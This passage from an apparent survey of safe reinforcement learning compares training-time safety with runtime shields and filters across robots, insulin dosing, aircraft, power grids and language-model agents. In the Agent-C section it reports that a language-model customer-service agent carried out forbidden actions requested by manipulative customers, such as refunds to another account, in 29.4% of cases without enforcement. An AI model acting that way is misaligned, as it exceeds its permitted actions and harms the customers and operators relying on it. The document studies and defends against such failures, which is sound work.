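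Both of these methods need a short list of actions to check. Other policies generate a continuous movement in several stages, starting from noise. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) enforces barrier functions during those stages, changing each intermediate movement only as much as needed to remove its predicted collisions.

Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, instead sample several complete movements and choose among them. They use linear temporal logic because many instructions for robot arms concern events that have no useful margin. If "the light is on" counts as 1 when true and −1 when false, a hand that barely misses the switch gets the same −1 as a hand moving away from it. Their controller works as follows:

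1. A policy trained on demonstrations proposes several short action sequences.
2. A second network predicts which event each sequence will lead to, such as the light turning on or the drawer opening. It learned this from the same demonstrations.
3. An automaton built from the formula records which parts of the instruction are complete. A state d transitions from completion has the value γᵈ, where γ is between 0 and 1, and a state that can never lead to completion has the value 0.
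4. The controller executes the sequence with the highest expected value, updates the automaton and repeats.

Suppose the instruction is "press the button, then open the drawer" and γ is 0.5. The starting state has a value of 0.25, and the state after pressing the button has a value of 0.5. A sequence with an 80% chance of leading to the button press scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. A sequence that will probably open the drawer first and has a 10% chance of leading to the button press scores 0.275.

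If a safety requirement has a useful margin, such as distance from a forbidden region, the controller can refine the chosen action sequence. It uses a learned dynamics model to predict the resulting trajectory, then adjusts the actions to increase the margin.

In a simulated workspace with a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door, the controller completed an average of 94.3% of runs across six compound instructions. The policy had learned from six hours of people operating the arm, without any formulas. Two earlier methods, which generate states and actions together, always predicted trajectories that satisfied single-event instructions, but the arm usually failed when it carried out the actions, for example by leaving a drawer open when the predicted trajectory showed it closed.

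The safety tests added a requirement to a simple task. The table shows how often the arm met both.

| Task and requirement | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off a switch, avoiding a region | 42% | 98% |
| Move a door, keeping the hand at a set angle | 0% | 82% |
| Close a drawer, keeping the gripper open | 0% | 98% |

A physical arm also learned from 130 demonstrations to pick up a box and pour from it into two bowls. In all five trials, it then satisfied a new formula that required it to alternate between the bowls for three full cycles. Five successes in five trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as 55%.

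This is empirical evidence under Kim and colleagues' grading of safety claims, with neither a formal guarantee nor a statistical bound. Zoellner and colleagues say they do not guarantee that the policy satisfies the formula, because the controller considers only the next event and can miss later obligations. The event predictor and the dynamics model both come from the demonstrations. The experiments tested them on new combinations of familiar behaviours, but not on heavier objects or a worn arm.

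### Rules for language-model agents

A customer-service agent calls tools to look up orders or issue refunds, and many of its safety rules concern the order of those calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. One rule requires the agent to look up the customer by email and confirm that an order belongs to that customer before opening it. Other rules require a later call, such as closing a file after opening it, or forbid calls with certain arguments.

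When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and looks up any facts needed to apply the rules, such as how the customer paid. It translates the record and the rules into first-order logic, and a solver checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, and the model is open-weight, Agent-C discards the rejected text and generates a different call from that point. Commercial providers do not expose all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C prompts their models again from the start. After too many failures, it records an error instead of making the call.

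These rules are either satisfied or violated because they concern discrete events. An agent that opens a stranger's order one call before checking the customer's identity has disclosed just as much as one that never checks. A customer number that differs by one digit belongs to someone else. A rule that caps refunds at $100 would have a margin in dollars, but most rules have no useful measure of a near miss, so they provide little signal for margin training or soft reweighting by margin.

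Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from a standard benchmark, in which another language model plays the customer. With Agent-C, the agent obeyed the rules in every run. The last two columns count only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Tasks | Obeyed the rules unaided | Completed unaided | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
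| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Agent-C's enforcement did not reduce task completion, partly because a run that breaks a rule counts as a failure anyway. It did increase the average task time with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds. Newer models may break fewer rules unaided, but Agent-C's guarantee does not depend on the model.

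Agent-C can give a hard guarantee without a model of physical dynamics because it has an exact record of the calls and can query the database. The guarantee assumes that nothing else changes the database in the meantime. An unfamiliar or manipulative request cannot weaken the check, because it examines the proposed call, not the conversation that led to it. In 17 retail scenarios where the customer asked for something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

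Enforcing the rules does not correct errors in them. An impostor who knows a customer's email address passes the identity check, and a newly added tool that no rule mentions is unrestricted. Kamath and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could write the retail rules from a plain-language policy, and in one test these rules gave the same results as handwritten ones. As with deadlines for robots, rules that require a later call are harder to enforce than prohibitions. Agent-C can stop an agent from reading a file it has not opened, but it cannot make the model close one. If the model tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error, and its guarantee covers only sessions that end normally.

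## Experiments comparing training with enforcement under shift

Unlike checks on tool calls, shields for physical systems usually depend on predictions, which can fail when conditions change. Five simulation studies tested policies with and without a shield after such a change. None trained a policy on an STL robustness margin, so their evidence on margin training is indirect.

### One training patient, nine new ones

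The diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues is the most thorough test of constrained training under shift. A policy had to keep a simulated patient's blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Every five minutes it could recommend a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither. Insulin acts slowly, so a second dose can push glucose dangerously low if the first is still working.

The study covered three age groups, each with three kinds of patients: those with type 1 diabetes who used an insulin pump, and those with type 2 who did or didn't use one. For each of the nine combinations, every algorithm trained on one simulated patient in one-day runs. The policies then treated nine other patients for seven days each. These patients absorbed insulin and responded to it differently. The table shows the share of time that glucose stayed in range.

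| Algorithm | Training patient | New patients | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met the target of keeping glucose in range 80% of the time for the patient they had trained on, but missed it for new patients. On average, they left glucose out of range 14% of the time with the training patient and 25% with new patients, or about two and a half more hours a day. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, failed even on its training patient, so its result is not evidence about generalisation.

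The gap is weak evidence about the limits of training in general, because a policy trained on one patient had no chance to learn how patients differ. Kwon and colleagues used only one patient because data on individual patients are scarce in practice. Training on a varied group might have narrowed the gap, as training on varied scenes made SafeVLA's robot safer. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the test patients were harder to treat. Training a separate policy on each test patient would have shown how much of the drop this explains.

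Time in range is also a lenient average. The STL formula "glucose is always between 70 and 180" would be false for almost any seven-day run that spent 14% of its time out of range. A more realistic formula might require glucose to return to the range within an hour of leaving it.

### What the glucose shield added

The shield takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, pairs each with every meal size, and uses a neural network to forecast glucose over the next two hours. If the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the action's score before the scores become probabilities. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of the action by e⁵, or about 148. The probability of a risky action would therefore fall from 90% to about 6% with a penalty of 5, and to about three in a million with a penalty of 15. If every combination the shield checks looks risky, they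 all receive the same penalty, and the policy may then choose a dose the shield never checked.

Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL with a probability of at most α, an action that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above over the forecast period with a probability of at least 1 − α. The average forecast error was 2.8 mg/dL in the main test. But in a separate test on unseen data, it ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, and it exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. The theorem's assumption looks doubtful for those five. The shield also stops using forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. The policy then acts unchecked, even though part of that range is below the safe limit.

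Across the seven competent algorithms, the shield still raised time in range by an average of about 5 percentage points for type 1 diabetes, 9 for type 2 with a pump and 5 for type 2 without one. PPO-Lag gained the most, rising from 78.8% to 93.0% in type 2 patients with pumps. PCPO gained at most 3 points, because the shield can only reweight what the policy proposes.

A second shield used fixed rules modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It blocked insulin when glucose was below 100 and falling, forced a meal when glucose was below 70, and forced a dose of insulin when glucose was above 250 unless plenty of insulin was already active. The table shows the effect of both shields on PPO-Lag's policies for type 1 diabetes.

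| Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Forecasts | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules prevented most low-glucose events but caused so many high ones that overall control got worse, as it did for most of the other algorithms. A forced insulin dose could lower glucose too far, triggering a forced meal that raised it again. The rules worked as designed, but they reacted to current readings instead of forecasting the delayed effects of insulin and food. A barrier filter that constrains a robot's distance from an obstacle but ignores its momentum has a similar flaw.

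The forecasting shield also had information that the policy lacked. Its network was trained on 15 days of simulated data from each age group, then adjusted to each test patient using that patient's readings. Kwon and colleagues tested the network on five further days and describe the split by days, not by patients, so its training data may have included the nine test patients. Adjusting to the individual reduced forecast errors by only 1–10%, so the broader training data probably mattered more. The experiment therefore compares a policy trained on one patient with the same policy plus a forecaster trained on a larger pool of data. Training the policy on that larger pool too would show how much of the gain comes from enforcement itself. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that even this forecaster might fail after an unannounced meal or acute stress.

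### An aircraft and a tighter formula

Only one of the five studies, *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, uses an STL formula. A policy sets the throttle of a simulated F-16, and the formula requires the aircraft's speed to stay within 5% of a target throughout the last 10 seconds of a one-minute run. The policy's reward penalised speed errors and abrupt throttle changes and gave a bonus for being within 5% of the target, but it did not include the formula or its margin. The simulation tracks only speed and engine power and assumes straight, level flight, so it is much simpler than a real aircraft.

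The experiment compared the policy alone with two shields. Despite its name, the "rule-based STL shield" only limits how fast the throttle can change and does not evaluate the formula. The other shield predicts the speed for the next 0.6 seconds, uses conformal prediction to allow for errors, and looks for a throttle setting whose worst-case margin is positive. Each entry in the table is the share of 20 runs that satisfied the formula.

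| Conditions | Formula | Policy alone | Throttle limiter | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Within 5% for the last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild stress | Within 4% for the last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate stress | Within 3% for the last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong stress | Within 2% for the last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

Strong stress combined a different aerodynamic model, a cap on the throttle, noisy readings, delays and a change of target speed halfway through. The formula also became stricter at the same time, so a run that ended 3% off target would pass in the first row of the table but fail in the last. The table therefore cannot show how much of the decline came from the new conditions.

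The average margins suggest that the stricter formula was responsible for much of it. Under strong stress, no run can have a margin above 2 percentage points, and the policy alone averaged 0.6. If 60% of runs satisfied the formula and the rest had an average margin of b, then

0.6 ≤ 0.6 × 2 + 0.4b, so b ≥ −1.5.

In the failed runs, the largest error over the last five seconds therefore averaged at most 3.5%, within the original 5% band. The policy may have performed fairly well under the new conditions by the standard it was trained to meet.

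These figures may be unreliable, because the throttle limiter's results are inconsistent with each other. If only 75% of its runs satisfied the formula, its average margin could be at most 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points, but the reported average is 1.7.

Twenty runs per entry support only broad conclusions. Under strong stress, the three versions succeeded in 12, 15 and 19 runs. The conformal shield probably helped, because a gap as large as 12 against 19 would occur only about 2% of the time if the policy had the same true success rate with and without it. The gap between 15 and 19 could easily be chance, and 19 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of 75%.

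The conformal shield's success is also an empirical result, not a consequence of its guarantee. Its error allowance was calibrated on runs in nominal conditions, without the new aerodynamic model or the added delay, and aimed for only 70% confidence in each prediction. Even in ordinary conditions, the aircraft took longer to settle after a change of target speed with the conformal shield (6.3 seconds) than with the policy alone (2.3 seconds).

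### A training term and a shield, separately and together

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the effects of training and enforcement. Two kinds of simulated robot performed four tasks, such as reaching a goal without coming too close to hazards. In training, each run multiplied gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. Test runs used more extreme factors, from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and added two hazards in three of the tasks.

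Kwon and colleagues added a training term, a shield, or both to an ordinary constrained algorithm. The training term discourages the policy from favouring actions that are close to others with a high expected long-term cost. The shield estimates the current physics from the robot's recent movements and predicts where each of several candidate actions would take the robot. It subtracts an allowance for prediction error, then picks at random from the safest candidates, or takes the least risky one if none passes the safety check. The shield's predictor learned only from physics within the training range, so this is a fairer test than the diabetes study.

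Combining the training term with the shield gave a consistently good balance between reward and violations in the unfamiliar conditions. Each also did well alone, but less consistently. The standard algorithms were generally worse or more erratic, even though they received the true values of the physical factors and the new versions had to infer them. Both training and enforcement therefore contributed to safety under shift in this study.

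However, the sizes of these effects under shift appear only in a plot. The exact figures are for training conditions, where the shield adds no clear benefit to the training term. The tables allow 48 comparisons between the term alone and the term with a shield, across different robots, tasks, base algorithms and numbers of candidate actions. The shield lowered the violation rate in 22 of them. In one task, driving in a circle, the training term reduced the share of steps with a violation from 13.4% to 2.2%, and adding the shield gave between 2.0% and 4.3%. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors, which can make the shield rank actions wrongly. The shield may matter more under shift, where the policy makes more mistakes, but its prediction errors may matter more there too.

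Their theorem shows another limit. If the error allowance fails with probability δ at each step, and no action passes the check in a fraction ε of steps, the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ).

With δ at 2%, as in the experiments, the bound is 2% if a safe action is always available. If none is available in 10% of steps, the bound rises to 11.8%. A shift can raise both the 2% and the 10%.

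In the same study, training one robot with physics that varied between runs, instead of fixed physics, reduced the standard algorithms' total return from 25.9 to 16.5 and raised their total cost from 18.0 to 38.4, even though the algorithms received the varying values as inputs.

### Shields that leave the policy stuck

A shield that blocks dangerous actions also needs a policy that can propose better ones. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained policies on a small simulated grid and then cut one of its transmission lines. At each step, a policy could disconnect a line or do nothing. The shield simulated each action one step ahead and replaced any that would overload a line with doing nothing. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

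| Controller after a line outage | Steps survived (out of 200) | Peak line load (limit 1) | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the ordinary policy's survival time, but the average peak load was still above the limit. Doing nothing can also cause an overload when a line is already out. The two-level policy, which first chooses a broad goal for the grid's layout, never failed. The shield blocked only one action for every four of its runs, so at least three-quarters of those runs survived with no action blocked. Most of the improvement over the second row must have come from the policy, though Malik reports no outage test of the two-level policy without a shield.

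Malik also moved the controllers to a much larger grid without retraining. All four versions survived all 200 steps there. Peak load was 0.88 for the ordinary policy without a shield and 0.87 for the two-level policy with a shield. These results do not support Malik's conclusion that ordinary policies generalise poorly and need the new design. The paper is weak evidence either way, because it describes its variants inconsistently and still contains drafting instructions.

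A small grid world shows more clearly how a shield can leave a policy stuck. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to reach a goal with Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns both the value of each action and a model of the environment. When they then placed obstacles across the learned route, the agent followed it anyway and crashed. A simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" prevented the crash, but the agent then stayed in front of the obstacle forever. In a second world, where a gate stayed closed for the first few steps, the same shield worked because the agent only had to wait.

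Jin and colleagues propose a shield that uses the learned model to simulate the next few steps with the shield active, then revises the agent's action values for nearby squares. With a short look-ahead, the agent reached the goal in about 1.06 times the minimum number of steps in both worlds. After retraining in the changed worlds, the agent took 1.00 and 1.35 times the minimum. With no look-ahead, the new shield also left the agent stuck in the first world.

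The comparison between training and enforcement is unfair because the shield received a safe fallback and a correct model of which moves were safe in the new world, while the agent observed only its own position. No reward or penalty in the original world could have taught the agent to avoid obstacles that it had never met and could not detect.

### The missing comparison

The table summarises what each study trained, enforced and changed.

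| Study | Safety in training | Enforcement | Shift | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Limit on a cost based on glucose risk | Glucose forecasts or fixed rules | New patients | Same policies with and without a shield |
| F-16 | Reward for accurate speed | STL formula or throttle limiter | New dynamics, noise, delay and target, with a stricter formula | Same policy with and without a shield |
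| Hidden parameters | Limit on cost, with or without an extra term | Predicted distance from hazards | More extreme physics, more hazards | Extra term, shield or both |
| Power grid | Penalty for overloads | One-step load forecast | Line outage or larger grid | Two kinds of policy, with and without a shield on the larger grid |
| Dyna-Q | Penalty for collisions | Correct model of safe moves | New obstacles or a closed gate | Same policy with and without a shield |

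None of the five studies trains a policy on a formula's margin, enforces the same formula during operation, and tests all four combinations of using or omitting each method under the same shift. The hidden-parameter study has the right structure, but it measures safety with a cost function instead of a formula, and all its policies were trained with constraints.

For the docking robot, such an experiment would compare a policy trained on the task reward alone with one trained on the task reward plus the formula's margin, testing each with and without a filter that enforces the formula. Suppose tests on a wet floor gave these made-up violation rates.

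| Training | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 40% | 10% |
| Task reward and margin | 20% | 4% |

Margin training would then be useful either in place of the filter or alongside it. If the last figure were 10% instead of 4%, margin training would not reduce violations with the filter in place, though it might still reduce the number of corrections the filter makes. If the filter's model assumed a dry floor, the results with the filter might be little better than those without it, which would be evidence against relying on enforcement alone.

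The two policies would need the same network, amount of training and range of training conditions. A third policy, trained with a fixed penalty for violating the formula, would show whether the margin has any effect beyond that of an ordinary penalty. The formula should stay fixed while the conditions change one at a time and by increasing amounts, for example with less grip first, then larger sensor errors, then longer delays. The filter's model should come from the same data as the policies. A second filter, given the correct floor grip, would show how much of enforcement's benefit depends on knowing the new conditions.

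The experiment would also need far more than 20 runs per combination. It would need about 430 runs per combination to have an 80% chance of distinguishing violation rates of 10% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 4,700 to distinguish rates of 1% and 0.5%. Those runs should come from several independently trained copies of each policy, because thousands of runs of one copy would show how safe that copy is but not how reliably the training method produces safe policies.

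## Training with a safety filter and then removing it

The five studies above used shields to protect policies during operation. A designer can also train a policy behind a filter and then remove the filter, hoping the policy has learned to do what the filter enforced. The robot would then need no accurate model or extra computation to stay safe at deployment. But removing the filter is itself a distribution shift, because the filter corrected the policy's mistakes during training.

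### How a filter hides mistakes from the policy

In the barrier-function example, a robot was 1.5 m from an obstacle and the filter limited its speed to 1.0 m/s. Whether the policy requests 1.0, 1.6 or 3.0 m/s, the robot drives at 1.0 m/s and the reward is the same. Training therefore doesn't favor the safe request, and the policy may request 3.0 m/s. Without the filter, the robot would drive at that speed.

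Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). They prove that an accurate critic gives all such requests the same value, so its gradient does not point towards the safe one. In their simulated quadrotor example, the policy never learned to propose safe actions, although the best action was safe. Building the filter into the policy's network does not solve the problem. A slightly less unsafe request still produces the same corrected action, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

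The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects an action, often in proportion to the square of the correction. With a weight of 1 and a filter that caps speed at 1.0 m/s, the penalty would be 0.36 for a request of 1.6 m/s, 4 for 3.0 m/s, and zero for 1.0 m/s.

The filter also keeps the robot out of near-collisions, so the policy gets little practice at escaping from them, even with a penalty.

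### CBF-RL with and without its filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine a barrier-function filter with a safety reward during training. If h′ is the rate at which the safety measure h would change under the policy's request, and c is the size of the filter's correction, the safety reward is

min(h′ + αh, 0) + e^(−c²/σ²) − 1.

The first term is the robustness margin of the barrier condition, capped at zero, so the policy gains nothing from extra clearance, unlike in margin training. The rest of the reward falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction grows. In the example above, h is 1.0 m and α is 1, so with σ = 0.5 a request for 1.6 m/s scores −0.6 − 0.76 = −1.36, while a request for 1.1 m/s scores −0.14. Yang and colleagues multiply this reward by 100 in their navigation task, where progress towards the goal earns at most 20 per step.

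Four versions of a simulated robot were trained to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows how often each version succeeded in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | With filter at deployment | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Task reward and filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Task and safety rewards | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Task and safety rewards and filter | 99.0% | 92.7% |

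Training with the filter but no safety reward produced a policy that relied heavily on the filter. When the filter was removed, this policy did 12.7 percentage points worse than one trained on the task reward alone, a gap far too large to be chance. A likely reason is that the task reward included a small penalty for collisions, which the filter prevented the policy from ever experiencing.

Most of the improvement when the policy runs without a filter comes from the safety reward. Success was 91.9% with the reward alone and 92.7% when the filter was added in training, but with 1,000 environments for each policy, a gap of up to about 2.3 points could easily be chance. The filter did prevent collisions during training and speed up learning.

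Adding random noise to the robot's motion, with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed, made the difference clearer. Without a filter at deployment, the policy trained with both the filter and the safety reward succeeded in 91.7% of environments, against 87.6% for the one trained with the safety reward alone. A gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 400 comparisons. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the combined method is less affected by noise. Its success rate fell by 1.0 percentage point and the other's by 4.3, but the difference between these drops is not quite statistically significant. These calculations account for chance in the choice of test environments, but not for variation between training runs.

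The tests also closely resembled training. The layouts were new, but they came from the same kind of random generator, and Yang and colleagues added the motion noise during training too. The results therefore show that a policy can learn much of what a filter enforces, but they don't show whether it still behaves that way in unfamiliar conditions.

Trials on a physical humanoid robot add some evidence of this, because the robot's movements and sensors differ from the simulator's. After training in simulation with domain randomisation, the robot avoided obstacles without a filter, even when an operator's commands would have driven it into them. It also climbed outdoor concrete stairs and indoor stairs with 30 cm steps. A policy trained without the filter or safety reward stumbled on the indoor stairs. However, Yang and colleagues do not report the number of trials or the failure rate for the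 robot, and the stair comparison does not separate the effect of the filter from that of the reward.

### How often policies depend on their filters

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to find out whether agents become dependent on their filters, and found that they sometimes do. The table gives success rates for one training algorithm and one kind of filter, averaged over ten copies of each agent with 100 tests per copy. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft had to approach another slowly enough to dock.

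| Task | Penalty for corrections | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balance a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Dock in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Dock in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Dock in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Dock in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum task already rewards staying near upright, which may explain why its policies did not need the filter. In two-dimensional docking, only some copies became dependent on the filter, although the copies differed only in their random seeds. Penalising corrections made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Across all the experiments, agents that trained without a filter and were penalised for actual violations were consistently among the best when tested without one. Hamilton and colleagues recommend training with a filter and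 a penalty when training itself has to be safe.

The size of the penalty matters a great deal. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted region. The table shows the drone's average score, out of 250, for different penalty weights.

| Weight of the correction penalty | With filter | Without filter |
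|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a weight of 10 or more, removing the filter did not lower the average score, which measures only how closely the drone followed its path. Without the filter, policies violated the constraints at every weight, though less often at higher weights, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the filter. Their results also suggest that some of the dependence in the docking tasks may come from too small a penalty, a possibility that Hamilton and colleagues left for future work.

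### Phasing out a shield

A designer can also weaken the shield gradually, so that the agent starts to experience the consequences of its mistakes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested this on six grid tasks in which the agent could not observe everything. They kept the shield on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, then applied it with a probability that fell from 1 towards 0. At a probability of 0.9, for example, one unsafe choice in ten goes uncorrected, and the agent can learn from the penalty.

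| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

Phasing out the shield instead of switching it off suddenly reduced violations after learning about a hundredfold. But it caused some violations during training, which would be unacceptable if each one meant hitting a person. Carr and colleagues recommend disabling a shield mainly when it is too cautious and the violations it prevents are not safety-critical. They tested the agents on their training tasks, so these results do not show how the agents would cope with new conditions.

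### Copying the filter's corrections

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, address both the hidden mistakes and the missing near-collisions. They train teams of simulated robots to cross an arena without colliding. The policy learns from the actions the robots carried out rather than the uncorrected actions it output. It also learns to copy the filter's outputs in states where robots are about to collide, which the program generates directly so that no robot has to enter them.

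The table shows how often at least one robot collided when the policies ran without a safety filter. The policies were trained with three robots and four obstacles, then controlled sixteen robots among two obstacles without retraining.

| Training | Three robots | Sixteen robots |
|---|---|---|
| Executed actions and copied corrections | 0% | 7% |
| Copied corrections only | 0% | 2% |
| Executed actions only | 8% | 100% |
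| Ordinary training behind the filter | 98% | 100% |

The robots meet far more often in the sixteen-robot test than in training, so it does test the policy outside its training conditions. Copying the safety filter's corrections made the largest difference in this test. Adding reward-based learning helped more robots reach their goals but raised the collision rate from 2% to 7%.

The full method had no collisions in 1,800 runs across six settings with one or three robots, which is consistent with a true average collision rate of up to about 0.17%. With several robots that could sense only their surroundings, a version of CBF-RL collided in 5% to 44% of runs. Gadipudi and colleagues had adapted CBF-RL to teams and a different learning algorithm, so the comparison may understate what the original can do. Physical drones trained with the new method completed 17 of 18 flights without contact,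 using positions from a motion-capture system.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the policy's errors can push a robot. Suppose the robot sets its velocity directly and the policy never breaks the barrier condition by more than ν. With a time step of 0.05 s and α = 3, as in their experiments, the safety measure satisfies

next h ≥ 0.85h − 0.05ν.

Each step shrinks the effect of earlier errors by 15%, as in the earlier calculation with L below 1. If a robot starts safe, h therefore never falls below −0.05ν/0.15, or −ν/3. The filter kept robots 7.5 cm further from obstacles than necessary, so the policy could violate the condition by up to 0.225 m/s without causing a collision.

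To turn this into a bound on the probability of a collision, they assume that no kind of state is more than C times as likely at deployment as among the states used for copying. This guarantee does not cover states that the program never generates, and neither do the earlier guarantees based on ratios. It also depends on an accurate model of the robots' motion, as a filter's guarantee does.

### Whether to remove the filter

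Yang and colleagues argue for removing the filter because a humanoid has limited computing power and noisy sensors. On stairs, for example, the filter had the position of the next step in simulation. The real robot had no view of the stairs and relied on sensing its own body, so a filter on the robot could not have calculated the distance to the step.

Saving computation is a weaker reason to remove the filter in their case, because their filter is a short formula. It matters more for teams of robots. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter took 0.3 milliseconds per step for three robots but 16.9 for twenty, about a third of the time available, and it needed every robot's position and intended action. Their policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needed no communication. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, compromise by building the barrier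 constraint into the network, which avoids a separate optimisation at each step.

The objection to removing the filter is that it was still preventing most of the remaining failures. In the CBF-RL tests, the best policy failed in 7.3% of environments without the filter and 1.0% with it, so the filter prevented about 86% of those failures. With noise added to the robot's motion, the rates were 8.3% and 1.0%. But the tests did not add noise to the robot's measurements, so they do not show how much a filter would help when sensing is poor, and poor sensing is Yang and colleagues' main reason for removing it.

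Keeping the filter after training does not have to make the policy worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with an ideal filter, which prevents every violation and restricts the policy as little as possible, can lead to the best safe behaviour if the same filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains policies to avoid unnecessary corrections and calls using the same filter in training and deployment critical to its method. *FAITH* (2026) adds no safety term to the task reward, so its policies have little incentive to act safely without the filter. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a reward for stability could not replace the shield.

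Training with a permanent filter can also fix problems that the filter causes, such as a robot getting stuck in front of an obstacle. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) adjust a simple controller and its filter together to avoid this. In a simulation with five obstacles, the robot got stuck at one of three places in many runs before training, but reached the goal in every sampled run afterward. The method applies to linear systems, and Chen and colleagues did not test the controllers without the filter.

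A designer can estimate the effect of removing a filter before removing it. If the filter makes no correction during a run, the run would have been the same without it. So if 95% of runs satisfy the formula without correction, at least 95% would satisfy it with the filter removed, under the same conditions. The designer can repeat this count in a new building before deciding whether to remove the filter there.
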